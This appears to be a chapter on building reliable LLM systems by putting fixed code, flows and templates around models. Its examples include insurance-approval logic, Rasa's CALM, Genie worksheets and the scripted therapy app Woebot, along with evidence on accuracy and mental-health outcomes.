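The model attributes the mother's type 2 diabetes to the patient and returns "yes" for that diagnosis. The A1C of 5.4 is between 3 and 20, so it passes the check in line 2. Line 5 finds a diagnosis, and line 6 approves the request. Every line correctly implements the insurer's policy, but the decision is wrong because the patient doesn't have diabetes and has a BMI below 30.

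A mistake in the other direction would harm a patient. Suppose a man with a BMI of 34 gave up a cheaper drug after three weeks because it made him vomit. If the model doesn't count that as a failed attempt, the program denies coverage. The insurer's policy may well define a failed attempt, but the code has no rule about vomiting and receives only the model's "no".

If the log keeps the four facts, the auditor can trace each error to line 1 and to a single answer, which is much better than searching an agent's entire history. But the reason the model gave that answer lies in its parameters. NormCode would preserve the exact text the model received, but that text doesn't explain why the model confused the mother with the patient.

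A programmer can narrow the gap by requiring the model to quote a sentence that supports each answer and having the code confirm that the sentence is in the chart. A reviewer who sees "Mother has type 2 diabetes" next to an approval will notice the problem at once. This works less well for a "no", since there may be no sentence to quote, and the reviewer then has to read the whole chart. The quoted sentence also may not be what led the model to its answer.

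Reading errors compound over the facts in a decision, as failures do over the turns of a conversation. The insurance decision uses three facts. If the model read each one correctly 80% of the time, as it did with key fields on invoices, and the errors were independent, it would get all three right in only 51% of cases. Even flawless rules can't make up for that. This is not an estimate for any real insurer, because accuracy on doctors' notes may differ from accuracy on invoices, and a wrong fact doesn't always change the decision.

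Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that agents built to a particular design can't break the rules their programmers declare, whatever the models propose, and that the log records every decision. But Sterling acknowledges that if a rule fails to express the real policy, the system will still enforce it and do the wrong thing.

### When nobody knows the steps in advance

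Fixed code works best when a job's structure is public and stable. *A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) describes a program that assigns customs codes to goods. The tariff is divided into chapters, headings and subheadings, so the program goes through them in that order and calls a model for a narrow judgment at each stage.

Diagnosing a new machine that keeps failing has no such order, because the result of each test determines which one to try next. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, relays advice that developers should first check whether a single model call is enough. If it isn't, they should use a fixed workflow when they know the subtasks, and let a model choose the steps when those depend on intermediate findings. The developers of Compiled AI and Blueprint First agree that open-ended work is better left to ordinary agents.

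A fixed program can stop when it meets a case its programmers didn't plan for, which many expert systems failed to do. Alibaba's program for diagnosing crashes in an Android app has no procedure for one type of crash, and it reports that gap instead of guessing at a cause. In an experiment, engineers removed a check on whether the evidence pointed to an actual code change, and the program named a nonexistent file as the cause.

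Some designs let a program change its plan within limits. In *Kaer* (2026), a model writes a plan and software checks it before work begins. After that, the plan can change only through seven kinds of repair, which include inserting and removing steps. An auditor can inspect each change, but no one can read the final sequence of steps in advance.

The best evidence about how companies build agents is *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or on trial. Sixteen had defined the workflow in advance, and only one let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment where automatic tests checked the results. In a separate survey of deployed systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. Teams said they had deliberately given up some capability to keep control.

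Many of these workflows are looser than the insurance program above. One of the 20 teams also handles insurance approvals, and its agent always looks up the coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks, but it decides how to proceed within each stage. The team discovers mistakes slowly, through financial losses or delays for patients, whereas XCON's maintainers heard about problems from the factory much sooner.

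Pan and colleagues collected their data between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional contacts, and they warn against treating the percentages as unchanging. Agents have since become able to work unattended for more than a day, so fixed workflows may now be less dominant.

People who build workflows for themselves seem less careful about supervising them. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines 6,003 public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating tasks by connecting ready-made steps. Only a small fraction include a step that requires a person's approval. In the rest, if a model mistakes a mother's illness for her child's, the next step acts on the error.

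## Narrow conversations built from flows and templates

Developers can divide a conversation between plain code and a language model, much as the insurance program divides its work. A chatbot has to work out what the user means and then reply. A short program can handle the reply much more easily than the interpretation, because developers can choose the chatbot's wording but can't control how users phrase things.

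Suppose the subject is three facts about a composer, with ten ways to word each fact and no fixed order. The number of ways to report all three is

10³ × 3! = 6,000

A program that writes the report needs only one of these, while a program that reads such reports has to recognize all 6,000, plus any its programmers didn't think of. The writing program still needs content, so its task is easiest when a database or a fixed procedure supplies it.

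### Text generators that models wrote

Lango and Dušek (2025), in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, had language models write programs that turn facts into English. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object. Given (Chopin, birthplace, Poland) and (Chopin, birth year, 1810), a program might write "Chopin was born in 1810 in Poland." Several copies of a model share the work:

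1. One receives the list of relations for a topic and invents test cases, at least three per relation. It gets no examples written by people.
2. Another designs the program by listing its functions and what each should do.
3. A third writes the functions one at a time.
4. The program runs on the test cases, and a model judges whether each output contains all the facts and nothing else.
5. If any tests fail, another copy decides whether to rewrite certain functions or start again with a new design.

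The result is a single Python file, averaging 168 lines, that runs without any model. A typical program groups the facts by subject, turns each group into a clause and builds a sentence from it.

Six specialists checked 100 outputs from each of three systems: the set of programs GPT-4.1 had written, the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.3, and BART, a smaller network trained on people's descriptions of similar facts.

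| Outputs with this problem, out of 100 | Python programs | Llama 3.3 | BART |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim the data doesn't support | 0 | 5 | 40 |
| A smaller invention, such as a misspelled name | 0 | 7 | 22 |
| A missing fact | 6 | 6 | 25 |
| Bad grammar or awkward wording | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 8 |

The programs may sometimes invent facts even though none were found in 100 outputs. If 3% of all outputs contained invented facts, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. An automatic judge, which can make mistakes, flagged additions in 2.9% of outputs on the full test set. The table also compares GPT-4.1's code with a different model's prose, so it can't show whether GPT-4.1 would have done better by writing the sentences itself.

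The programs' main advantage is that people can trace and repair their output. Lango and Dušek gave two software engineers 25 outputs, each with one word highlighted, and asked which line of code had produced that word. An answer counted as correct if deleting the line removed the word. The engineers were right every time and took 9.6 seconds on average. They also fixed all the omissions that the specialists had found, nearly always within five minutes.

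The programs were also faster, finishing the test set in 7 seconds on an ordinary processor, while BART took 249 seconds on a graphics processor and Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds.

An earlier system from the same group was far longer. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024) had a model write a separate rule for each training example that existing rules didn't cover, which produced 3,408 rules. The model then wrote about 110,000 more for combinations of relations that might occur together, but these hardly changed the scores. The median rule has five lines, so the collection probably runs to more than half a million lines. The newer system covers the same data with 16 programs, or about 2,700 lines. The earlier rules made serious mistakes more often than the model that wrote them, with unsupported claims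 in 13% of 75 outputs, compared with 7% for the model.

Part of the improvement may come from GPT-4.1 being a better programmer than the older model, since weaker models also wrote worse programs in the newer system. But the earlier method also had the model write one rule at a time instead of a general program. Because the model saw only one example at a time, it had little chance of finding what the examples had in common.

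Each short program covers one topic and a fixed list of relations, so it can describe a new composer but not a relation missing from its list. Some programs crashed on new test sets that used a different date format. Lango and Dušek also tested facts with switched names and facts about invented things, and used Llama 3.3 to judge the grammar.

| Test data | Grammatical, Python programs | Grammatical, Llama 3.3 |
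|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 73% | 75% |
| New factual data | 73% | 98% |
| Names switched | 52% | 82% |
| Invented things | 74% | 94% |

Llama 3.3 graded its own outputs here, which may have raised its scores. On the data with switched names, however, it flagged unsupported additions in 21% of its own outputs and 7% of the programs'. Llama may have drawn on information about the real people and places from its training, whereas the programs use only their input.

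A second experiment used facts taken from conversations, but the programs didn't receive the earlier messages. Such a program can write that Chopin was born in Poland, but it has no way to detect that the user just asked where "he" was born and that a one-word answer would be enough.

### Flows that decide, models that translate

A program that takes part in a conversation also has to interpret messages, and here developers do use language models. Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning*, describe CALM, a system sold by their employer, the chatbot company Rasa. For each task, a developer writes a flow, which is a fixed set of steps with explicit conditions for moving between them. A simplified flow for sending money is:

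```
transfer_money:
  description: send money to another account
  steps:
    - collect: recipient
    - collect: amount
    - action: check_funds
    - collect: confirmation
    - action: execute_transfer
```

The full version has branches for a low balance, a refusal and a failed transfer. The developer also writes a template for each question, such as "How much do you want to send?" The language model reads the conversation, the available flows and the current state, and translates the latest message into commands from a short list, but it never chooses the next step. The following conversation combines several of Rasa's examples.

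| The user writes | Commands from the model | What the fixed code does |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to send money to John" | StartFlow(transfer_money), SetSlot(recipient, John) | Skips the question about the recipient and asks for the amount |
| "$100" | SetSlot(amount, 100) | Checks the balance and asks for confirmation |
| "Actually I meant $45. Also what's my balance?" | SetSlot(amount, 45), StartFlow(check_balance) | Corrects the amount, reports the balance, returns to the transfer and asks for confirmation again |
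| "yes" | SetSlot(confirmation, true) | Sends $45 to John |

Most assistants built on intents would fail on the third message, because it contains both a correction and a new request. Here the model produces one command for each. All flows in CALM share ready-made patterns for handling corrections, interruptions and cancellations. An assistant with 100 tasks therefore needs 100 flows and a handful of patterns, instead of separate code for every combination of task and complication.

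The model can also use context that an intent classifier discards. If the assistant asks whether the user is traveling in economy class and the user replies "sadly", the model sets the economy-class slot to true. But it can't remove or change a flow's steps, so a user who tricks the model still can't skip the balance check. The developer can also make the code ask for confirmation even when the model has already filled the slot.

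Bocklisch and colleagues built a banking assistant with CALM and another with intents, and tried both on 71 test conversations. CALM passed 68 (95.8%) and the older design 34 (47.9%). The conversations averaged 7.8 turns, so if every turn were equally risky, these results would correspond to success rates per turn of about

0.958^(1/7.8) ≈ 99.5% and 0.479^(1/7.8) ≈ 91%

CALM would thus reach the level that a ten-turn conversation requires. But Rasa wrote the tests, and its developers used them as a guide while building both assistants. The tests also varied what users do rather than how they word it, so they barely test how well the language model handles unusual phrasing. The CALM assistant took 1,169 lines of code and data, while the other took 1,713. A small team can read all 1,169 lines, but it can't read GPT-4, the model the assistant calls, in the same way.

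### Forms instead of paths

*Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the sequence of steps with a form. A developer lists the fields, the type of value each accepts, when each is needed and what happens once the form is complete. Users can fill in the fields in any order and several at a time, so five fields allow 541 different sequences. A decision tree would need a path for each sequence, while the form needs five entries.

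In one of their examples, a student enrolling in a course asks for the maximum number of units. One model call separates the question from the enrollment, and another turns it into a database query. Fixed code runs the query, detects that the student hasn't chosen a number of units, and issues instructions to report the answer and ask for the missing value. A final model call writes a sentence that does both. Unlike CALM's standard replies, this sentence is new each time, but the code has already determined its content.

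Sixty-two people tried either Genie or GPT-4 Turbo, which had access to the same data and functions but decided for itself what to do.

| Task | Completed with Genie | Completed with GPT-4 Turbo alone |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a restaurant | 91.6% | 54.5% |
| Submitting a support ticket | 80.0% | 0% |
| Enrolling in courses | 80.0% | 10.0% |

Each figure comes from only about ten conversations, and current models would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo did alone. On its own, GPT-4 Turbo often submitted forms too early or invented information, and followed instructions less well as conversations went on. Genie's accuracy fell much less because its code kept track of the state.

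Genie's model misread 8.6% of messages. If these errors were independent, only 41% of ten-turn conversations, about the average length, would be free of them. Yet users completed about twice that share of tasks. One likely reason is that users can correct Genie, because it repeats its interpretation of a question in the answer and asks for confirmation before any action with consequences.

### Woebot's scripted therapy

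Developers have also used scripts for mental health, where the stakes are higher than in booking a table. The app Woebot led people through exercises from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), in which they learn to notice and question distorted negative thoughts. According to its maker, Woebot Health, staff wrote every line and clinicians reviewed it. The conversation followed a large decision tree, and at certain points small trained classifiers sorted the user's text to choose a branch. Users could also tap suggested replies, which the program did not need to interpret.

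CBT suits this design. Alison Darcy, the founder of Woebot Health, argued in a company post that the exercises are about the user's thoughts, so they can succeed even if the chatbot doesn't understand the user perfectly. ELIZA relied on the same feature of therapy but didn't teach users anything.

*Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports the first trial, in which 70 students received either Woebot or an ebook about depression. After about two weeks, the average depression score was 11.1 with Woebot and 13.7 with the ebook, on a scale from 0 to 27. Anxiety didn't differ between the groups. The benefit is uncertain because the students knew which one they had received, and 31% of the ebook group dropped out, compared with 9% of the Woebot group. When asked for the worst thing about Woebot, ten students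 mentioned its limits in conversation, such as failing to handle unexpected answers, and four complained that it went in loops.

*The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 later studies of various chatbots. On the scale it used, 0.2 is a small benefit and 0.8 is a large one. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

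| | Rule-based chatbots | Chatbots based on language models |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) |
| Anxiety | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |

With a benefit of 0.27, a randomly chosen user would end up better off than a randomly chosen person in the comparison group about 57% of the time. The estimates for language models are higher, but so imprecise that the true effect could range from considerable harm to a very large benefit. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of studies of young people, also found a significant effect on depression for rule-based chatbots but not for generative ones, whose results again varied widely.

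### The same app with and without a language model

*Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial that Woebot Health ran in October 2023. The trial randomly assigned 160 adults to a rules-based version of Woebot or one in which an early OpenAI model wrote some of the replies. Both versions had the same few exercises.

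| | Rules-based | With a language model |
|---|---|---|
| User's problem described correctly | 178 of 258 (69%) | 286 of 292 (98%) |
| Satisfaction, out of 32 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Bond with the chatbot, out of 5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

People liked the two versions about equally, even though the language model was far better at understanding, which is the half of the work that is hard to do with rules. About two-thirds of each group believed they had the generative version. Darcy suggested that when Woebot checks its interpretation with the user, it comes across as empathy even if the interpretation is wrong. Checking also means that the user can usually correct a misunderstanding with one more message, before it sends the whole exercise in the wrong direction.

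The trial was too small to show that the versions are equally good, and all its authors worked for Woebot Health. It excluded people who had recently attempted suicide or had a plan to do so. It also tested the language model inside a tight structure, with filters on its inputs and outputs. Reviewers found no breach of the safety rules in 2,207 generated texts, though one reply to a user who felt hungover suggested that drinking can mean "having a good time and creating memories". A clinician reviewing that line in advance would presumably have cut it.

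### Why the app closed

Woebot Health shut down the app on June 30, 2025, eight years after its launch, as HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025) had reported in April that it would. Darcy gave regulation as the reason, saying in STAT's *Why a pioneering therapy chatbot shut down* (2025) that AI was moving faster than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could regulate it. *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (Aguilar, 2025) reports that meeting the FDA's requirements was expensive and difficult even before the company considered generative AI. The agency had also published no guidance on how to test products based on language models. Its advisers met to discuss generative mental health devices in November 2025, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

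*Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* adds a commercial explanation for the closure, a general shift in preference toward generative systems. Both explanations could be true, and neither implies that the scripts had stopped helping people, so the closure is poor evidence about what scripted conversation can do.

Yara AI, a competing therapy chatbot that used generative AI, closed for a different reason. Its co-founder Joe Braidwood shut it down because he had concluded that AI becomes dangerous when somebody in crisis reaches out, according to Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025). Yara's developers had tried to train it on the insights of mental health experts. When Woebot's classifier flagged a message as alarming, Woebot replied with a scripted offer of helplines. That response was limited,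 but clinicians could read it beforehand. However carefully the script was written, it couldn't help when the classifier missed a message.

### When templates are enough

Flows and templates work well under four conditions.

| Condition | A task that meets it | A task that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Data or a fixed procedure supplies the content | Reporting a bank balance | Explaining why somebody's brother went quiet at dinner |
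| Developers can list the requests in advance | Sending money or blocking a card | Talking about whatever a stranger brings up |
| Users can correct a misunderstanding before it does harm | Confirming a transfer | Recognizing that somebody is suicidal |
| The same words suit everyone | Giving a standard questionnaire | Comforting a child whose dog has died |

Templates work better than free conversation for the questionnaire. Clinicians can compare two patients' scores only if both answered the same questions, so a chatbot that reworded a question to sound warmer could make the comparison invalid. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* found that rule-based chatbots administer such questionnaires reliably.

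Users notice the limits when they want something that nobody planned for. A customer who asks Rasa's banking assistant to add a partner to a credit card gets an apology. An optional model call can reword the apology to mention the card, at some risk of changing its meaning, but the request still isn't fulfilled. Some of Genie's support-ticket conversations stalled because the user refused to give information that the form required, whereas a clerk could have asked why or left the field blank.

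The loss is harder to measure in therapy. A Scientific American reporter told Woebot about panicking over a big work deadline and got seemingly rote responses. The reporter found conversations with Woebot and Wysa, a similar app, "prescriptive and flat". A general exercise on negative thoughts may still help with the panic, but it can't help the user decide which part of the work to drop.

Developers can respond by adding flows. Rasa's test assistant used about 84 lines per flow, so a thousand flows would take roughly 84,000 lines, which people could read one flow at a time. The model doesn't have to consider every flow at once, because CALM can first select the 20 whose descriptions best match the message. In Rasa's tests, those 20 always included the right one. But Genie's interpretation was less accurate with seven worksheets than with two, so adding tasks may also make them easier to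 confuse.

A flow also needs steps, and the developer of a bank transfer flow knows them before the customer writes anything. A friend of the woman whose brother went quiet at dinner might start by asking her what they had been talking about, but the next question would depend on her answer.
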